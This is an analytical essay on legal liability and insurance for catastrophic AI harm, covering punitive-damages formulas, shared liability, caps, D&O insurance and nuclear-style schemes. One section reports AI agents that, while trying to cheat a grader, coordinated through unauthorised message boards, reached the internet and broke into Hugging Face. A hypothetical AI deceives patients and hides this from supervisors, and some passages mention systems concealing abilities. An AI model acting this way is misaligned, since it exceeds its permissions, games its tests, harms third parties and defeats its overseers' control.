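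PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for wildfire losses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and paid insurers and local governments entirely in cash. Individual victims were to get $13.5 billion, but half of it came in PG&E shares, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments* reported. The trust set up to pay them had to wait for the share price to recover before it could sell. The first instalment, in March 2021, covered 30% of each approved claim, according to Insurance Journal's *California Fire Victim Trust Has Received 250K Claims So Far* (2021), and some families had been waiting for it since a fire in 2015.

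By 31 October 2026, the Fire Victim Trust had awarded victims $19.57 billion and paid them $13.96 billion (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). Its final distribution, on 14 October, brought payments to 71.25% of each claim, leaving victims about $5.6 billion short. In the example above, victims would receive 2% of their losses even if all the company's assets went to them.

PG&E survived because California needed its electricity, and its survival gave the victims' shares their value. A company whose main business was a banned AI project could not lawfully continue that business, so its shares would be worth little or nothing to victims. The criminal case against PG&E did little to make up for the limits of tort liability. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison.

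### Where tort works well

Tort law has advantages for smaller harms. It needs no new agency, since victims bring the cases and the courts already exist. It also doesn't require anyone to predict which systems will be dangerous. Judges can apply the duty of reasonable care to a chatbot, a hacking agent or something nobody has thought of yet, whereas a computing threshold may be out of date within a year. Ramakrishnan makes this flexibility central to his defence of negligence liability, because the same model can write software, give medical advice and run a business.

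The incentives also work when the company can pay. Suppose the company with $1 trillion faces a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage to hospitals, and could halve that chance for $50 million. The precaution would save it $100 million in expected damages, which equals the reduction in expected harm to others, so the company should take it without a regulator's order. Under tort liability, it can also look for a cheaper method that a regulator might not have known about. A company that size could pay even for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman says caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, provided its assets kept their value.

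Experts on AI policy doubted most legal remedies for larger harms. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 types of measure over three rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the two most promising types, and put government restrictions and mandatory rules near the bottom. The panel was small and met in early 2025, before the escapes and bills of 2026, so its views on political feasibility may be out of date. Its preference for disclosure still supports Ramakrishnan's worry, because a liability system that punishes companies for knowing about their risks works against one of the two types of measure the panel rated highest. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments urgently need to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs, even if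 courts improve the law of negligence.

Lawsuits over small accidents can also make large ones less likely. A developer that strengthens its test environment after compensating a hospital also makes it harder for a more dangerous system to escape. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, would build on this by adding punitive damages when a small accident reveals a much larger danger. But he accepts that this method depends on small accidents happening first, and a system able to hide its abilities until it could defeat its developers might not cause any.

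## Proposals to make tort law reach catastrophic risk

Courts usually award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to punish outrageous conduct. Gabriel Weil would use them to charge companies for disasters they risked but did not cause. Because a company can't pay for a catastrophe after it has happened, he would make it pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

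### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. Few patients volunteer, so the system deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

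The patients would probably not win that much under present American law. Negligence would be hard to prove, so Weil would rely on strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. He expects this to encourage safety research too, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes gains by inventing a better safety method, whereas negligence law mostly requires it to use established ones.

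Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. He would prefer legislatures to announce the new rules before any accident, because companies take more care only if they expect to pay damages. He would also put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund and require developers to carry liability insurance.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil says he favours a carbon tax but not an AI tax, because every tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage, while two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A court hearing a case after an accident can at least use what the accident revealed.

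The proposal needs a boundary between harms a company can pay for and harms it can't. Weil told AXRP that liability policies cover at most around $10 billion, although his original paper put the boundary at $1 trillion. He would set the boundary low at first and raise it for a company that proved it could insure more.

### The damages formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for the award to one claimant:

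*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *S* is the claimant's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm that the company could never pay for, found by multiplying the chance of each such catastrophe by its cost.
- *CP* is the claimant's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm that the company could pay for, so *CP / CT* is the claimant's share of it.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the claimant's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If measures that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut it by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
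- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the harms the company could pay for.

Suppose the system deceived 50 of the patients but injured the other 50 by miscalculating their doses. Teaching it not to deceive people would also make a catastrophe less likely, so *EP* is 1 for the deceived patients. Fixing its arithmetic would reduce that risk much less, so *EP* is 0.2 for the others, and the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient would receive about $33.3 million and each of the others about $6.7 million.

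The total is still $2 billion, because elasticity affects only how the claimants divide it. Even if every precaution against these injuries did almost nothing to reduce the larger risk, *EP* and *EA* would fall together and the company would owe the same amount.

Weil defines *CT* as expected harm, but adds that courts would in practice estimate the harm the system had actually done. The choice greatly affects the award. Suppose the chance of the trial going wrong was 10%. If the court uses the actual harm of $10 million, the company owes $2 billion when the accident happens, but before deployment it expects to pay 10% of that, or $200 million. If the court uses the expected harm of $1 million, the award rises to $20 billion and the company expects to pay the full $2 billion. Only the second calculation makes the company bear the whole risk, but few companies could pay a $20 billion award.

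### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Weil's idea can be applied to a real case, the events of July 2026. In May and June of that year, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models found ways to leave one another messages in a shared software store and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not allowed either in many of the experiments. An internal team saw some of this in late May.

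On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. They decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity brought the software store down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing its models' hacking skills. The company says the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had created another message board.

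Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* cites findings by METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents took part. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents also gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, but that the company found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

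OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. Most already had the answer but expected the grader to check how they had found it. The grader did not check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot", which is also Weil's term for the accidents his proposal depends on.

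Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, sought redress from OpenAI without going to court, asking it to publish the agents' records and make a $100 million commitment, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, alleging that the company broke California's computer crime statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops developers from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

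LASST may have trouble showing that it can sue. The computer crime statute gives a claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, and LASST was neither. LASST says the breach forced it to spend resources educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of harm in a 2023 case under the state's unfair competition law, so the argument has some support. But The Pulse of NH reports that LASST wants a court order against further intrusions and unsafe practices, so even a victory might not test Weil's approach to damages.

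Hugging Face would be a more natural claimant for damages. The same statute allows punitive damages for wilful violations, but only on clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. California law also generally requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company was involved. The staff who let the evaluation continue in June may have been too junior to meet this requirement. Strict liability would not remove it unless legislators also changed the rules on punitive damages.

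### What a court would have to estimate

Suppose, using invented figures, that Weil's rules applied and Hugging Face proved $20 million in losses while everyone else together proved $5 million. Hugging Face would receive 80% of the punitive damages if its elasticity equalled the average. If the court considered only a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the award would depend on how likely the court thought that catastrophe was.

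| Assumed chance of catastrophe | *N* | Punitive award to Hugging Face | Multiple of its $20 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $0.8 million | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $8 million | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $80 million | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $800 million | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $8 billion | 400 |

Honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100, which could mean an award of $800 million instead of $8 million. The assumed cost matters just as much. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so eight billion deaths would count as $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that would make *N* $80 billion, without counting people not yet born.

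The court would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person with OpenAI's information would have seen it at the time. Weil says that the accident itself must not raise the estimate, though the way a system fails can show what its developer should have known. The choice of date matters because a jury might think the risk was small when OpenAI began the training runs in May but much larger when it resumed testing in July, after several warnings.

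Weil suggests using tests to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system could have taken it and, if so, how likely it was to do so. The sum of the expected harm from these routes would be a lower limit for *N*, since experts may overlook other routes. OpenAI could argue that its agents were only trying to pass a test. The claimant could reply that hundreds of them had coordinated without permission and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

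The elasticity would depend on which precaution was considered. Better isolation of test environments would also help contain a more dangerous system, whereas removing a few exposed passwords would have prevented little beyond this intrusion. Weil would base the calculation on the most cost-effective precautions the developer could have taken, so the parties would also argue about what those were.

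### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. An Alabama jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The state's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million, which the Supreme Court still found grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between punitive and compensatory damages, and the other penalties for similar conduct.

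*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages more important. The Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. In Weil's drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. In the Hugging Face example it would pass 9 to 1 once the assumed chance of catastrophe exceeded about 1 in 4,400.

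*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious problem for Weil. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not parties to the case. A jury may consider potential as well as actual harm, but the relevant potential harm is harm to the claimant. Almost all of *N* is potential harm to other people.

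Weil admits that the barriers are formidable but notes that some precedents allow high ratios. The best example is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million, more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. In the AXRP interview, he added that a statute might satisfy much of the Court's concern about fair notice. That argument is plausible for the limit on ratios, but fair notice would not overcome the rule on harm to others. A legislature might avoid that rule by having the company pay *N* to the state as a civil penalty. Courts would then ask whether the penalty was grossly disproportionate under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

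A ban on AI development would make part of Weil's proposal easier to carry out. A company that recklessly broke the ban would already meet the usual mental requirement for punitive damages, so states would not have to change that requirement. The ban's penalties would also show how seriously legislators took the conduct, although the Supreme Court warned in *State Farm* that criminal penalties are a poor guide to the size of an award.

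English law would need to change more. Since *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), English courts have mostly reserved punitive damages for abuses of power by officials and for wrongs that the defendant expected to profit from even after paying compensation.

### Jury guesswork and unsuitable near misses

Cristian Trout raises the constitutional problem and three others in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). It may be hard to find accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would estimate the connection between accidents and catastrophes inconsistently, and companies might respond to the unpredictable awards by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. Trout prefers a state insurance scheme with fees based on risk.

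Weil replies that juries don't need to be precise. If their mistakes are as often too high as too low, companies will still expect to pay about the right amount. He argues that any other safety policy also depends on someone's estimate of the risk, and that regulators must make theirs earlier and with less information.

The second point is persuasive, but the first leaves out the limit on what companies can pay. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $20 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $10 billion in assets expects to pay only $5 billion. Random errors therefore weaken deterrence even if juries have no bias.

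A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that increases punitive damages for each item an accident matches on a list of ways AI could become catastrophic. Weil considers the weights arbitrary and doubts that courts could decide every item with a yes or no. He would accept a simpler formula from a legislature if someone found a good one, but doesn't think the technical knowledge exists yet.

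The Hugging Face intrusion gives some reason to think that suitable near misses exist, which Trout doubts. It caused limited damage, and many of the measures OpenAI announced afterwards, such as stricter isolation and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, should also reduce larger risks. But it does not show that a court could measure the connection between such an incident and those risks. OpenAI also made these changes without facing punitive damages, so the case provides little evidence of how much Weil's proposal would add.

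### Disasters without warning and hidden accidents

Weil accepts that governments would need other tools for a system that caused a catastrophe before any smaller accident. He thinks such cases may be less common than they seem. A system might reveal itself early because it pursues a narrow aim without trying to avoid detection, or because it tries to seize resources and fails. In theory, liability could deter developers even if no accident had happened, as long as they believed a smaller accident was likely to come before any disaster.

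Developers might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the drug example, suppose the company trains its system to treat patients honestly, which cuts the chance of a failed trial from 10% to 1% but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%. If courts use actual harm for *CT*, the company's expected punitive damages fall from $200 million to $20 million, even though the risk of catastrophe has not changed. If courts use expected harm, the expected damages stay at $2 billion, but the company would owe $200 billion if the trial failed, more than it could pay.

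Weil acknowledges this problem and says the formula should therefore weight elasticity heavily. But his published formula uses elasticity only to divide a fixed total. Reducing the total when elasticity is low would stop companies from paying for an unrelated risk, but it would also leave that risk unpunished. This seems to limit what lawsuits over small accidents can do.

A company can also hide an accident by offering the victim a generous settlement in return for silence, since a public trial could cost it far more than the victim's losses. Weil's method would work better if companies also had to report incidents to a regulator, with penalties large enough to make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it.

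### Making rival companies pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which other frontier AI companies would pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. He takes the idea from the American funds through which insurers cover the policyholders of a failed competitor.

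Suppose company A causes $500 billion of harm and can pay only $100 billion. Companies B, C and D have risk shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, so they pay $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion of the remaining $400 billion. If A's project has a 1% chance of causing this disaster, B faces an expected cost of $2 billion from a project it does not control. An outside audit that halved the risk would reduce B's expected cost by $1 billion, C's by $600 million and D's by $400 million.

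This scheme gives A's rivals a reason to monitor A and to share safety tools they might otherwise keep to themselves. It could also make the race between the companies less intense, because one that pushed a competitor into cutting corners might have to pay for the resulting harm. A would have no new financial reason to be careful, since it already stood to lose everything it had. The scheme therefore depends on rivals being able to influence A, and a statute might have to give them the right to demand an audit.

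The rivals may also leave the work to one another. If the audit cost $1.2 billion, it would be worthwhile for B, C and D together but not for any of them alone. They would have to share the cost, and agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests an express exemption to remove doubt.

An antitrust exemption would create a risk of collusion. Three companies that agreed to delay their next models for safety reasons could also keep their prices high, and a costly safety standard could keep new companies out. Congress could limit the exemption to agreements that the antitrust authorities had reviewed. Companies that shared the cost of damages would also all want to defeat victims' claims, perhaps by keeping quiet about what they had learned from monitoring each other.

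Friedman would address free-riding mainly by making the company that causes the disaster exhaust its own assets before its rivals pay. He would allow exceptions if the company's failure would be dangerous, for example because a less careful buyer might acquire its technology. In those cases, its rivals' payments could be loans that it had to repay. He also argues that companies would reduce their own risks to lower the shares they must pay. The formula he sketches would reward this only weakly, because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its care.

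The scheme would raise much more money to cover a large disaster, but not an unlimited amount. Investors might sell every AI company's shares after such an event, so the rivals could lose much of their value just when they had to pay. It would also be hard to include a secret project. Lawful companies would object to paying for an illegal project's mistakes, though the prospect of paying would give them a strong reason to report such a project.

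### Joint liability and executives' own money

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes strict, joint and several liability for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Weaker, narrower or more passive systems would remain under ordinary liability rules.

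Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any of the parties responsible for an injury. If one company trained a model, another adapted it and a hospital chain used it, the victim could sue whichever had the most money. That company could then seek contributions from the others. This helps when the developer is bankrupt but a customer is not. Unlike Friedman's scheme, it does not reach a competitor that had no part in the harm.

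Personal liability would raise little money after a catastrophe. A chief executive with $1 billion would cover 0.002% of a $50 trillion loss. Its value is as a deterrent, because executives would still owe their own debts after their company went bankrupt. To preserve that deterrent, the law would have to stop companies and insurers from paying on executives' behalf. Aguirre also wants hard limits on the computing power used for AI, so he treats liability as an addition to a ban.

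### Safe harbours and caps

Some legislators have instead offered AI companies protection from lawsuits. A safe harbour protects a company that meets certain conditions, while a cap limits how much it can owe. As first proposed, California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some civil claims, according to Pillsbury. By May 2025, certification would only have led courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

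The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is weaker still. Audits are voluntary, and in a lawsuit over harm from a developer's model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A jury might treat a good audit as evidence of care but could still find the developer liable. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving auditors, so the rule will have little practical effect before then.

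This seems a reasonable compromise. Developers get some credit for letting outsiders test their systems, which reduces the incentive to stay ignorant of risks. A complete defence would be much harder to justify, because no auditor can yet certify that a highly capable model is safe.

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, if the developers publish technical information about it. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It also has little relevance to an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory, because the harm would not arise from a professional's use of the AI.

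Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the defence applies to penalties that the state's attorney general seeks, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary tort claim. Legislators can also help developers by leaving liability out of a bill. California's 2025 transparency law lost its liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

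Older limits on punitive damages would block Weil's awards in many states. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater, and Nebraska does not allow them at all. Under the Florida rule, the patients in the drug trial would each receive at most $500,000 in punitive damages instead of $20 million.

Weil also opposes capping compensation, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators, because a cap would leave the public with the risk that developers most need to reduce. If Congress capped AI damages at $16 billion, a company with $1 trillion in assets would have no more reason to prevent a $50 trillion disaster than a company with $16 billion.

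A federal AI law could weaken tort claims even without a cap, if judges decided that it replaced state law. Weil recommends a savings clause, which would preserve victims' existing rights to sue. A ban should include one, and should also state that no audit or certificate protects a prohibited project. Otherwise a developer could defend prohibited work by proving that it had followed good safety procedures.

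## Insurance, indemnity and compensation funds

A victim with a good legal claim still needs someone who can pay it, often an insurer. Under a ban on AI development, insurance could protect company leaders from legal costs, compensate people harmed by an AI system, and give insurers a financial reason to check on developers. These purposes can conflict. A policy that pays a director's fine weakens the deterrent, but if the insurer refuses to pay because the director committed a crime, the victims may get nothing.

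### Who pays for an accused director

Suppose federal prosecutors charge a director of a Delaware AI company with approving a banned training run. She denies it, and her lawyers expect the case to cost $12 million over four years.

Indemnity is a company's promise to cover the legal costs and liabilities that people incur while working for it. Under section 145 of the Delaware Code, a company can advance a director's defence costs as they arise, provided she promises to repay the money if she turns out not to be entitled to indemnity.

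If she avoids conviction, the company must cover her reasonable costs, even if the case failed on a technicality. If a jury convicts her, the company may pay only if she acted in good faith, reasonably believed that she was not acting against the company's interests, and had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. If shareholders sue her on the company's behalf, the company can help with her legal costs but generally not with the damages, because it would be paying itself.

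Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance usually has three parts. Side A pays individuals when the company can't or won't indemnify them, for example because it is bankrupt. Side B reimburses the company for indemnity it has paid. Side C covers claims against the company itself, which for a listed company are mainly claims about its shares. Delaware lets a company buy this insurance even for liabilities it could not lawfully indemnify, so insurers could fund the Boeing directors' settlement.

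Large companies buy D&O insurance in layers, and each layer pays once the one below it runs out. If five insurers each provided $10 million, the director's defence would use up the first layer and $2 million of the second. Defence costs normally count towards the limit, so her colleagues would have $38 million left.

### Why an insurer can fund a defence and then owe nothing

D&O policies normally exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but most apply the exclusion only after a court has made a final finding. Without that condition, an insurer could stop covering a director as soon as someone accused her.

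The Delaware Court of Chancery's *InterMune, Inc. v. Harkonen* (2023) shows how long a dispute over indemnity can take to resolve. Scott Harkonen, the chief executive of a drug company, directed a 2002 press release that presented a failed clinical trial as a success. A jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2009, and he challenged the conviction for another nine years. Insurers paid most of his defence costs, then invoked the exclusion for deliberate crime, and arbitrators ordered the company to repay part of the money. President Trump pardoned Harkonen in 2021, but the pardon did not overturn the conviction. The court held that he had no right to indemnity, because the jury had to find that he had acted in bad faith in order to convict him.

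The AI director could likewise have expert lawyers until her last appeal and then owe the company millions of dollars. If the final judgment established a deliberate crime, her insurer would also not have to cover any damages she owed to people harmed by the project. A conviction can therefore deprive victims of the insurance money they hoped to collect. They may do better to settle with her before the verdict, because a settlement without a finding of guilt does not normally trigger the policy's exclusion for deliberate crimes.

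A crime of recklessness, which both September bills include, would make the result less predictable. Harkonen's offence required an intention to defraud. A verdict that the director took an unjustified risk would not clearly establish a "deliberate" crime, so her insurer might have to keep paying. Nor would the verdict automatically decide whether she acted in good faith. The Delaware Court of Chancery described a case in which an officer of another company had pleaded guilty to offences that required no guilty mind, and a judge ordered a separate trial on his state of mind.

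| How the case ends | What the company can do | What the insurer probably owes |
|---|---|---|
| Acquittal, or prosecutors drop the charges | Must pay her reasonable defence costs | Reimbursement, up to the policy limit |
| Conviction for knowingly breaking the ban | Cannot indemnify her; can seek repayment | Nothing more after the last appeal; it may reclaim earlier payments |
| Conviction for recklessness | May indemnify her only if she meets the good-faith conditions | Defence costs and perhaps damages, depending on the wording |
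| Shareholders' claim on the company's behalf settles without a finding | Can pay legal costs but generally not the settlement | Costs and settlement, up to the limit |

Fines are harder to insure. Many policies exclude them, and courts often refuse to enforce cover for criminal penalties because the offender should bear the punishment. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning when it stopped a supermarket company from recovering a competition penalty from its own directors and employees, whose D&O insurance might have paid.

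### Whether a ban should forbid indemnity

A ban on AI development could forbid companies to pay their executives' fines. American law already does this for foreign bribery. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a company may not directly or indirectly pay a fine imposed on one of its officers. Britain's Companies Act 2006 forbids a company to indemnify a director against a criminal fine or the cost of defending a case that ends in conviction. The company may lend her the defence costs, but she must repay the loan if convicted.

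A complete ban on advancing defence costs would be a mistake. A defendant may need experts to explain a training run to the jury, and under section 22 of ControlAI's draft she would have to prove much of her own defence. Few engineers could afford this themselves. A ban could also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying the defendants' legal fees.

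The British rule is a good model for an AI ban because it lets the accused defend herself properly and makes a guilty executive bear the cost. Congress would have to write the rule into federal law, because otherwise Delaware's more generous rule would apply to anyone convicted of recklessness who met the good-faith conditions. Congress should also forbid insurance for the fine, but it should still allow insurance that pays victims, since cancelling that coverage would hurt the victims instead of the offender.

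### How insurers have treated AI

Insurers began to limit their exposure to AI in 2025. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. The broadest removes cover from general liability policies for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' (D&O) policies and some others, which applies to any actual or alleged use or development of AI. Under that wording, a director accused of taking part in prohibited AI development would have no cover from the start of the case, because the exclusion doesn't depend on a final judgment.

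The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from policies, though AIG said it had no plans to do so. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors over its use of pirated books.

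Other insurers saw a new market. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover losses from an AI tool's mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. These products suit ordinary business losses, such as those from a chatbot that promises customers the wrong refund. They are too small for a catastrophe, since even a $300 million policy would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

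### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Governments can require insurance for dangerous activities, as most do for driving. This gives victims a source of compensation and prevents companies from saving money by going uninsured. It also lets insurers decide who may operate, because a company that no insurer will accept cannot get a licence.

The United States has a more elaborate system for nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if they faced unlimited claims. The operator of each site must buy $500 million of private insurance, the most the market offers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

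If a nuclear accident costs more than $500 million, every US reactor operator pays a share of the rest, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors, this raises about $15 billion. Adding the first $500 million and a possible 5% surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act doesn't specify a source of funding.

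The Act has worked well for the accidents that have happened. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million. No American accident has required money from the second layer. If one did, the money could arrive slowly, because operators do not have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, they would take more than six years to pay in full.

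The cap may also be too low, which is why critics call it a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that the American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

An AI version would have fewer companies to share the cost. Ten developers would each have to contribute $1.5 billion to raise $15 billion, only 0.03% of a $50 trillion loss. Friedman's shared residual liability would raise more because it has no fixed cap.

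### Trout's state insurance scheme

Trout criticises the fees the government charged nuclear operators for its guarantee, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more safely. He proposes that the government insure AI disasters that private insurers can't, and charge developers according to the risk.

Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of each disaster in a regular survey.

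The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10% of their colleagues to put the risk of a disaster above 1%, but 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if most of the others do too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee.

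The scheme would avoid the judgment-proof problem by charging a company before any disaster. In the earlier example, the fee for a 1% risk of a $50 trillion disaster would be $500 billion. The $50 billion precaution would halve that fee, so the company would have reason to take it. If the project was worth only $100 billion to the company, the company would not start it.

These incentives work only if the survey's estimates reflect the precaution. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for more efficient algorithms, and in his sample question, experts estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount is to cause a disaster. If experts answered only that question, a careful laboratory would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, which is the same fault he finds in the nuclear fees. The government would need estimates for each developer, based on inspections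 of its safety measures.

Trout would spend part of the money on safety research, topping up projects that several companies supported. Under the formula he recommends, the government would add $12 million to a project if four developers each gave $1 million, but nothing if a single developer gave the whole $4 million. The formula rewards research that is useful to the whole industry, although companies might secretly agree to support one another's projects.

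Trout accepts that no government could pay compensation after an existential catastrophe. His fee is therefore a tax on the largest risks, and it works as insurance only for disasters that leave a government able to pay and victims to compensate.

### Evidence from Texas oil wells

The best evidence that financial requirements can change companies' behaviour comes from oil and gas. A company that drills a well must eventually plug it to stop pollution. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small driller could avoid that cost by going bankrupt and leaving the well to the state.

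Texas passed a law in 2001 that made drillers obtain bonds, which guarantee that an insurer will pay if the driller does not. Insurers charged more to companies with weak finances or poor safety records. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction to measure its effect. From March 2002, each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule began to apply to them.

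Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* estimates that about 10% of companies would have left the industry that year without the rule, and that the rule raised this share by five to six percentage points. Small companies reacted most. In the smallest fifth, 28% left in the first year, up from 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Production fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of companies.

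The environment also benefited. After the change, companies leaving the industry abandoned about three wells a month, down from about 16. The rate of environmental violations fell by about 23%. Violations fell among small drillers but not noticeably among large ones, and drillers with the worst records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

The estimates for exits are stronger than those for pollution, which compare the periods before and after the rule. Rising oil prices in those years may have given companies a reason to keep wells open. But large companies received the same higher prices and their violations did not change in a similar way, so the rule probably explains much of the improvement.

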